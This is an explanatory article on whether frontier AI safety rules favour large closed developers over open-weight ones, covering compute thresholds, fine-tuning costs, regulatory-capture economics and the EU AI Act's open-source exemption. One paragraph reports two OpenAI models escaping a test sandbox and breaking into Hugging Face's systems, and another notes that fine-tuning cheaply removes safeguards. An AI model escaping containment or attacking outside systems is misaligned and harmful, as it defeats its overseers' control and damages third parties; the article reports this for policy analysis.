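# Open-weight AI and frontier regulation: do safety rules favour large institutions?

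## What open-weight models are and why their regulation is disputed

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to input. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France publish the weights of leading models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written or proposed safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Critics fear that such rules will protect the large closed companies, or put the technology in the hands of security agencies and the military, at the expense of people who develop AI openly. Defenders of the rules answer that nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to check them for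 danger must do so before release.

### Closed, open-weight, open-source

AI models vary in how open they are. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, sending in text and getting text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but may keep the training data and training code private. Open-source AI has stricter requirements. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also publishes a definition of open-source AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must describe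 it completely.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many models advertised as open source are not fully so, because the data or part of the code is missing. In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma go further and divide an AI system into eight components, from chips and data to the people who do the work, each of which can be more or less open. They are right that calling a system simply open or closed hides a lot. For safety rules, though, the weights matter most, because an outsider who has them can run and alter the model without seeing the data.

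Someone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, so confidential data stays on site and the model keeps working if the network fails or the developer stops supporting it. They can also examine its internal workings, change it and pass copies on. They can do all this unobserved, whereas the provider of a closed model sees users' requests and can refuse some of them, alter the model overnight or close an account. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but others, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, need specialised hardware, which most people would have to rent.

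In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed models, but their safeguards blocked a large part of the work because it looked like hacking. It made headway with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. No company was in a position to block how that model was used, which would have been just as convenient for an attacker.

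### Fine-tuning, distillation and training compute

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters, producing a derivative model. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. If a developer has trained its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, someone who downloads the model can train it to comply again. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and they cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

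Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so the developer of a closed model can lose part of its lead to a rival who only uses the service. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by Microsoft's count, defends distillation as a normal technique and treats unlawful extraction from closed models as a separate problem.

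Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total, like litres, and not a speed. For scale, one Nvidia A100 chip running flat out for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, a figure from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

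C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters (in practice, weights) and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in a study also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the European Commission's research centre. To process one token, the model makes a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the model's error and takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Only active parameters count because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1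 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, against 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active for any given token, and 5 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

A newer Nvidia chip, the H100, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a thousand chips would take about seventeen days to train the model, at a cost of roughly $830,000 if each chip rents for $2 an hour. If someone then downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, the same formula gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which is fifty minutes of work for one chip and costs less than two dollars. A model of this size would have to be spread over several chips, which shortens the time but leaves the cost about the same. Only tests can show whether so little data is enough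 to remove a particular safeguard, but the price of computation is unlikely to stop anyone.

Lawmakers needed a way to identify frontier models before any harm occurred. Training compute is practical for this because a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, while a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can also check it. More compute also means more spending. On the assumptions above, 10^25 FLOP, the lower of the two thresholds that lawmakers have mostly used, costs about $14 million in chip time alone, and 10^26 FLOP costs ten times that, which puts both well beyond a student's budget.

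Heim and Koessler approve of the way compute thresholds spare small developers. They also call compute a crude proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, with tests of a model's capabilities then helping to decide which precautions it needs. They concede that a fixed threshold will catch developers with less and less money as chips and training methods improve, which matters for the argument about large companies. Distillation also makes compute a less reliable measure. When counting a distilled model's compute, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models leave out the compute used to train the model it was distilled from. A distilled model can therefore have some of an expensive model's ability while its own compute figure stays modest.

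### What an open release gives up, and what it spreads

Many safety duties assume that the developer still controls the model. A regulator may want a company to monitor misuse, patch a flaw or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the market, which the European Commission has the power to request. The provider of a closed model can switch it off the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than delete the copy on its own website. Even *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* accepts that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Licences do little to restore control. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

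Other duties are compatible with open release. A developer can test a model, write up the results, notify a regulator and warn users before releasing the weights. Because open weights are hard to monitor after release, the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI law encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand. Whether a safety rule conflicts with open release therefore depends on the particular duty and how legislators word it.

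Openness also has public benefits, as people who worry about its risks readily acknowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists outside scrutiny, easier research, wider adoption, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, credits open-weight systems with reducing market concentration. If that is correct, a rule that discourages open release harms competition even when it makes people safer. But openness can also benefit large companies. Nobel and colleagues warn that technology giants can use it to entrench their power, and Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the July letter.

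Much depends on how dangerous open releases are. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of possible safeguards, treats the extra risk of open weights over closed ones as unsettled. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and concludes that societies must also build resilience to them. On that view, a strict rule in one country can at best delay that spread.

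### Three different complaints

The dispute took its present form in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report to the government. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with its own compute threshold, and that autumn California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as DeepSeek's open-weight models were approaching the performance of the best American ones. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines took effect a year later. In June 2026 an American executive order set a classified threshold based on cyber capability rather than compute. By September, according to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and the AI Security Institute estimated that the leading ones were only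 four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

People who say that safety rules favour large institutions may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does little for the others.

Some critics allege deliberate capture, meaning that closed developers shape the rules to hurt their open rivals. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or another special interest, instead of the public. A security agency that used safety reviews to get control of the technology would also fit this definition. Brookings describes capture as the end of a process in which a few closed providers first come to dominate and policy then turns against new entrants. Evidence of deliberate capture would be records showing that a company asked for a provision that burdens open releases more than its own products, and that lawmakers adopted it even though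 the safety case appears weak. A company's public support for regulation is weak evidence, since its managers may sincerely believe in the danger. The charge is less convincing if the records show closed developers fighting the strictest rules, or if the provisions that hurt open models came from academics and campaigners with no commercial stake.

Regulation may also favour large companies without anyone having planned it. A rule that costs every developer $1 million adds 7 per cent to the cost of the $14 million training run above and 0.1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion run. Evidence of such an advantage would include compliance costs that stay flat as firms grow, small firms becoming less competitive after comparable rules in other industries, and developers giving up open release and citing the law as the reason. However, if only rich companies reach a rule's threshold, small ones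 have no compliance costs. And if developers covered by the rules keep releasing capable open-weight models, the effect cannot be very strong.

The complaint about impossible duties depends on what the law says and what the technology can do, not on anyone's motives or the developer's size. Neither Meta nor a start-up could disable every copy of a released model. Nobel and colleagues make this complaint about SB 1047, which in their reading would have imposed monitoring and post-release obligations that an open-weight frontier model could not satisfy. The test is whether the statute's duty continues after release and extends to copies the developer no longer controls. If the law limits the duty to copies the developer still controls, the complaint fails. A safeguard that survives determined fine-tuning would also weaken it. Where the complaint holds, the rule effectively bans open release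 of the models it covers. Such a ban might still be justified if a model would let an amateur do what now takes a team of experts, though the gain to closed companies would be one of its drawbacks.

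## The economic theory of regulatory capture applied to AI safety rules

Economists suspected established companies of using regulation against their rivals long before the debate over AI safety rules. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He asked why the American oil industry had sought import quotas, which cost the public $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, instead of a cash subsidy. His answer was that refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer to refining. He predicted more generally that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. In civil aviation, for example, the American regulator had not admitted any new major airline between its creation in 1938 and the time he wrote.

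Industries also want governments to restrict substitutes for their products, as butter makers want margarine restricted. In the early 1930s, when trucks were a new substitute for American railways, Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. An open-weight model is a substitute for a subscription to a closed one, so closed developers have a reason to want open release restricted.

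This establishes only a motive, though, and Stigler's article also contains evidence for the other side. The government gave the smallest refineries oil quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation writing in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary, objects that Stigler treats "the industry" as one body when companies often fight each other over rules. He also says the theory cannot easily explain why the United States soon afterwards deregulated airlines and trucking, or why it passed so many consumer and environmental rules in the 1970s. The point about divided industries matters most for AI, since Google sells closed models and also publishes the weights of weaker ones.

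In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how rules that suit an industry can also win sincere public support. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like the same laws because they shut down the competition for a day. The two groups need not even speak to each other. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the story to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists.

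Yandle also considered regulators' own incentives. A simple rule that applies to everyone leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce. A compute threshold that imposes the same duties on every developer above it is such a rule. If it also suits large companies, the reason may be administrative convenience rather than lobbying.

### Raising rivals' costs, and what counts as proof

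Suppose a rule adds $1 to an incumbent's cost of serving each customer and $3 to a smaller rival's, and the market price rises by $2. The incumbent then earns $1 more per customer. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it explains why a company might support a rule that raises its own costs. But open models are free to download, so their developers cannot recover a new cost by raising the price. They would be more likely to publish fewer models, publish them later or sell access instead.

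In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) find some of the best-known evidence for regulatory capture weaker than its reputation. In 1987 Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules had weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in southern states, and called this predation. In 1992 Kip Viscusi noted that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that a rule can also survive because of inertia, because American laws are hard to change, or because the public likes it.

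They are just as strict about incriminating quotations. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture. It shows that one man with a stake in the matter expected the Commission to be useful, but it is not evidence of what the Commission later did. A leaked email from an AI executive would have the same limitation.

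Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture is narrower than most. It requires regulation to be consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* A critic therefore has to show that the public lost something and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Even a large advantage does not count as capture if nobody sought it.

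The public interest is the hardest part of regulatory capture to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that it could be found in the statutes a legislature has passed. Capture would then mean a departure from a statute's purpose, and could be weak or strong. This works well for an agency that applies an existing law, but helps much less when the complaint is that companies shaped the law itself, as with many AI bills. Assessing that complaint requires arguing about whether the rule's safety benefit outweighs its drawbacks.

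### How a safety rule could hurt open developers

The simplest way safety rules can favour large companies is by imposing fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every developer to employ a safety team and commission outside tests, which together cost $5 million a year however many customers the developer has. That would be 0.025 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 10 per cent for one that takes in $50 million.

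Lawmakers can exempt small companies. The table assumes that companies with less than $100 million in revenue are exempt, and that profit before compliance costs is 10 per cent of revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption | Profit left, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0 | $5 million |
| $99 million | 5.1% | 0 | $9.9 million |
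| $101 million | 5.0% | 5.0% | $5.1 million |
| $150 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | $10 million |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% | $1.995 billion |

The smallest company is now better off than under a uniform rule, and better able to compete with the giant, but the problem has moved to the threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $99 million to $101 million loses nearly half its profit, and must reach $150 million to earn what it would have just below the threshold. It might limit its growth or sell itself to a larger firm. If the cost instead rose by five cents for each dollar of revenue above the threshold, reaching the full $5 million at $200 million, growth would always increase profit. This is easier to arrange for a fee than for a safety test, because a partial test is not much use, although a government could pay part of the test's cost.

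If an exemption is based on training compute instead, the relative burden depends on where the threshold is set. At the earlier estimate, chip time costs $14 million for 10^25 FLOP and ten times that for 10^26, so the $5 million duty adds 36 per cent to the cost of the cheapest run above the lower threshold and under 4 per cent above the higher one. If chip time halved in price, the 36 per cent would become 71. Like Heim and Koessler, Dean Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that fixed thresholds come to cover smaller firms, and he adds that these firms may be unable to comply. A developer just above a threshold can easily avoid the duty, since trimming a run of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP by 3 per cent brings it below the threshold with very little loss of performance.

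Training compute is also a less reliable sign of what a developer can afford when the model is open. A developer can charge for every use of a closed model, but anyone can host open weights, so a developer may spend $14 million on training an open model and earn little from it. Two developers just above the same compute threshold may therefore face the same duties with very different incomes to pay for them.

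Waiting for a licence can be expensive. Stigler cites an estimate that the administrative cost of federal reviews, including delay, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 per cent more expensive than gas sold within one state. If every AI developer had to wait three months before each release, the gap between open and closed models would stay about the same, but an established company could keep selling its previous model while it waited. A start-up that spends $4 million a month and has nothing to sell yet would spend $12 million over the same period. Reviewers also have a good reason to take longer over open models, since nobody can undo the release if the approval was a mistake, so open developers could wait longest even if the regulator had no bias against them.

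Liability could burden open-weight developers even more. Ball discusses proposals to hold frontier developers liable for negligence when a customer misuses a model and harms someone else, the best known being California's SB 1047. The provider of a closed model can defend itself with usage logs and a list of banned accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has neither, and may face a claim over a derivative model it has never seen and earned nothing from. Ball thinks misuse liability is a poor fit for any foundational technology, and points out that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company. Almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable in some sense, so a court would have trouble deciding where the developer's responsibility ends.

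Shifting all the duties to the people who adapt an AI model could make the final product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the creator of a general-purpose AI, for the specialists who adapt it, or for both. In this model, a weak standard for specialists alone can make the product less safe than no rule at all, while suitable standards for both groups improve safety and performance. The result is theoretical and may not describe any actual market.

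Standards are a subtler route to capture, because incumbents can shape them while being helpful. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers who regulate new technology usually lack technical experts, and that even the experts they have don't know how companies use the technology from day to day. Lawmakers therefore turn to the companies, which tend to recommend their own internal practices as best practice. A closed developer might sincerely propose continuous monitoring of users, rapid withdrawal of faulty models and strict secrecy about weights. These measures are sensible for a closed model, but an open-weight developer can't carry out any of them. A regulator that relies on the same companies to interpret the standard later will struggle to notice the problem. Some writers call this information capture.

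Dickinson's main case is California's privacy law of 2018. After a property developer threatened to put stricter rules to a popular vote, legislators hurried through their own statute, using some language from lobbyists. Dickinson argues that an early, broad definition of personal information threatened many small advertising companies but left the dominant platforms room to argue that the law did not cover them. Dickinson adds that large firms could absorb the costs more easily, but concedes that the law expanded users' rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. The case is hard to classify by Carpenter and Moss's standard because the industry certainly intervened, but the public was worse off only compared with the ballot measure, not compared with having no law.

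### When an exemption produces more openness

A legislature may try to protect open developers by exempting them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) works out when such an exemption would lead a company to open its model. In the paper's game, a generalist has built a general-purpose model, and a specialist may fine-tune it for a particular use. Before they move, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source and how much the developer of a less open model must pay in compliance costs.

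Openness, written ω, runs from 0 to 1, where values near 0 mean a closed service and 1 means everything is public. The regulator's threshold is θ and the cost of falling short of it is p, which the paper calls a penalty. The game then has three steps:

1. The two players bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model.
2. The generalist chooses ω, or withholds the model altogether.
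3. The specialist decides how far to raise the model's performance from its initial level α₀ to a final level α₁.

Revenue equals final performance. The generalist's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where the generalist pays p only if ω is below θ. The first term is income. As openness rises, negotiated revenue gives way to ε, the gain in reputation from having an open model. The second term is the cost of preparing an open release, and the third is the cost of running the model, at a rate c, which passes to users as the model opens. The specialist's payoff is

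(1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Dividing by ω makes improvement cheaper for a more open model and impossible for a completely closed one. The specialist does best by choosing

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

One weak model in the paper has α₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01. Without regulation, the generalist keeps it almost closed. Performance barely rises, to 0.102, and the payoffs are 0.047 for the generalist and 0.049 for the specialist. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5 and the penalty at 0.02, and the players agree on an 80 per cent share for the generalist, the generalist would get 0.059 after the penalty by keeping the model closed and about 0.061 by opening it to 0.5. The generalist therefore opens it, which raises performance to about 0.25 and the specialist's payoff to 0.104. Both players are better off than without the rule, because the specialist can now do useful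 work and the generalist has negotiated a large share of the proceeds.

The same policy fails when the model is strong. If α₀ is 1 and all else is unchanged, a closed model earns 0.79 before the penalty and an open one about 0.01. The penalty would have to exceed 0.78, about forty times the previous figure, to make opening the model more profitable. At 0.02, the generalist pays the penalty and stays closed. Qiu and colleagues describe this as deadweight loss, a cost that does not lead to openness. A penalty large enough to change the decision would mostly transfer income from the generalist to the specialist. If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, the generalist withdraws the model, leaving everyone worse off.

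An exemption therefore makes a developer more likely to publish its weights when the developer would lose little revenue from closed models, can meet the threshold, and would avoid duties expensive enough to affect its decision. A company with $20 billion in revenue from closed models will not publish its best weights to save $5 million, though a small developer whose model is too weak to sell well might. So an exemption can increase the number of weaker open models while the most capable models stay closed.

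The model has only one generalist, so it cannot show whether an open company loses ground to a closed rival. It also treats openness and performance as good in themselves and leaves out safety risks, as its authors acknowledge. The penalty, p, applies to closed models, whereas critics of safety rules mostly fear duties that are harder for open models to meet. If p applied to open releases instead, it would push developers towards closing their models, starting with those who were nearly indifferent.

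### Gains without capture, and capture without rules

A rule can be justified even if a company gains from it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules with good effects on balance can still restrict competition. Companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it in the United States, and large firms handle the expense far better than small innovators. Peltzman makes a similar point about the 2010 bank-safety rules, which led many smaller banks to leave the business. Few people conclude from the drug example that anyone should be free to sell untested drugs. The useful response is to ask whether a cheaper or better-targeted rule would give the same protection.

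Capture can also produce weak rules, or none. A company that persuades legislators to drop a testing requirement may defeat the public interest as surely as one that obtains a barrier to entry. Experts on American AI policy seem to worry more about weak or absent rules than about barriers to entry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers discuss), and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed opinions about how influence works and do not measure how often it succeeds.

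*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a research summary from AIAL, a group that studies AI accountability, reports 249 cases that fit its patterns of capture in 100 news and other articles about European AI legislation and three international summits. Its definition of capture covers any process by which public bodies come to act for corporations instead of people. These findings show that the accusation is common and what forms it takes. Meeting Carpenter and Moss's test would also require showing, for each case, that a rule changed and that the public was worse off as a result.

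*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) includes open release among the safety practices that companies can use to steer regulators' attention. If a large company publishes one model, advertises its openness and obtains an exemption from duties it could easily have met, that may also be capture. How strictly a rule treats open models is therefore a poor guide to who captured it.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technical, a few companies hold most of the expertise, and most people favour some kind of regulation. Metcalf also reviews proposals for limiting the danger and finds fault with them. These arguments are a good reason to look closely at who drafts a safety rule, but they are not evidence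 that any particular rule is captured. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege capture too often demand that a regulator be abolished without first asking how to protect it from capture.

Timing is also disputed. Dickinson would mostly leave new technology to the general law of contracts, fraud and injury, because lawmakers who act early know least about it and depend most on the industry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that waiting may make regulation harder, because if a few companies come to dominate AI, their lobbying power will grow too. Which argument is stronger depends largely on how fast the market is concentrating. Even under the general law, open developers could still face lawsuits over misuse.

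Ball's alternative aims to keep oversight without a single regulator. Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, accepts that frontier AI needs governing and that officials tend to defer to companies that know more than they do. But Ball finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all have something to lose from AI. A central agency would give them one place to press for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review its output. A government agency would also adopt new technology slowly, might not get enough money from Congress, and could struggle to win companies' trust with sensitive information.

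Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies, and developers could choose to submit to one. A developer that met the body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Competition between the bodies is meant to keep costs down and standards sensible. One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball's safeguards against this include government oversight of the bodies, though that leaves the government open to lobbying.

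*Both eyes open* (2023), a study of markets for private regulators, gives Ball some support. It argues that many regulators with overlapping responsibilities are harder to capture than one, though its mathematical model does not include capture. It also warns that AI companies could find ways to reward regulators for approving their systems, and that captured regulation may be worse than none if it reassures decision-makers who would otherwise have acted.

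Ball's scheme might encourage safeguards such as monitoring users for illicit requests and protecting against attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Ball acknowledges that open-weight developers often cannot do the first and can never guarantee the second. If the private bodies required both, only closed companies would get the protection from lawsuits, even though joining is voluntary. Ball calls the solution unclear. In 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change, and left the decision to whatever system of governance emerged.

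## How the EU AI Act treats open-weight models

The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its duties, as the regulator does in Qiu and colleagues' game. The exemption covers three duties, mostly paperwork, and excludes the most capable models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

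The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the AI Omnibus. Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026) lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that it postpones the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. From December 2026, the law also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who have not consented, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. None of these changes affects the compute thresholds or the exemption for open models.

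### Two compute thresholds

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much compute, which costs roughly $140,000 on the chip-price assumptions used earlier. The compute threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, while a smaller model with a wide range of abilities is.

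*EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 FLOP because the examples it had found below that level came from universities and non-profits that trained models purely for research. The change therefore mostly helped developers with little money.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It presumes that a model above this threshold matches the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk, meaning serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely. Some dispute whether the figure is still sensible. Developers must estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold. The estimate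 may be off by up to 30 per cent. It must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded data, but can leave out failed experiments.

A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark scores. The developer must prove this, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as something the developer must provide anyway. The standard for "most advanced" changes over time, so the developer of a model well behind the leaders has a reasonable case, which should help open-weight developers who trail the closed ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which lets it apply the extra duties to a distilled model that is much more capable than its compute suggests.

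### What the exemption lifts

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain the exemption. The table compares developers' duties for ordinary general-purpose models, models that qualify as open source, and any model with systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
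| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

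The legislators made the exemption because they thought that open models help research and innovation, and that a model whose weights, architecture and instructions are public is already fairly transparent. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because published weights reveal little about what the data was or whether the developer had permission to use it.

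The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because, according to *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance". Publishing the weights lets other people inspect a model, which is a fair substitute for some of the documentation, but it does not test the model for dangerous abilities or prevent anyone from using them. Officials who judge a model's risk will also want to know how its developer trained and tested it, and they can't learn that from the weights. This weakens the argument for lifting the documentation duties alone on the grounds that open models with systemic risk are just as transparent as smaller ones.

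### Which licences qualify

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The European Commission's disqualifying restrictions include limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, and a requirement to get a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users. Developers may require people to credit them or to share modified versions on the same terms. They may also forbid specific uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

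Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 fails this test. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model has to ask Meta for a separate licence. Only a few of Meta's largest rivals are that big, but under the guidelines the clause disqualifies the model for everyone. Some Mistral models also fail because they were released for research use only. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which many Chinese developers use, have no such restrictions.

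The developer must not make money from access to the model either. Charging businesses while letting academics use it for free counts as monetisation. So does collecting personal data from people who download it, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. The developer may sell optional support. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, offering a model through an open repository is not in itself monetisation.

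### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act places its duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If a developer uploads a model to Hugging Face, the developer, not Hugging Face, is the provider. Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

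If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Modifiers who exceed the cutoff need only document their own changes and data if the original was an ordinary model. If the original had systemic risk, the new version does too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties.

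The Commission currently expects few modifications to meet the one-third test. It chose a relative figure so that people who adapt small models would not be at a disadvantage, since adapting a small model also takes less compute. The guidelines are less clear about merging, which combines the weights of several models. A merged model's total must include the compute that went into all its parts, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a model above 10^25 FLOP. Yet the merging itself takes almost no compute, so under the one-third test the person who did it seems not to be a provider.

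A European company can also become responsible for a model without changing it. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. It may then have to document a training process it never saw. A large foreign developer can thus avoid the Act and shift obligations onto smaller European companies that use its model, although they are free to choose another.

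### Llama 3.1 405B as a worked example

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold, so a 30 per cent error would not change the result. The model is too large for the open-source exemption, and the clause about 700 million users would disqualify it even if it were smaller. Meta must therefore meet every duty in the table unless it persuades the Commission that the model is no longer among the most advanced, which should not be hard by late 2026. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, the Act's deadline for models from before August 2025.

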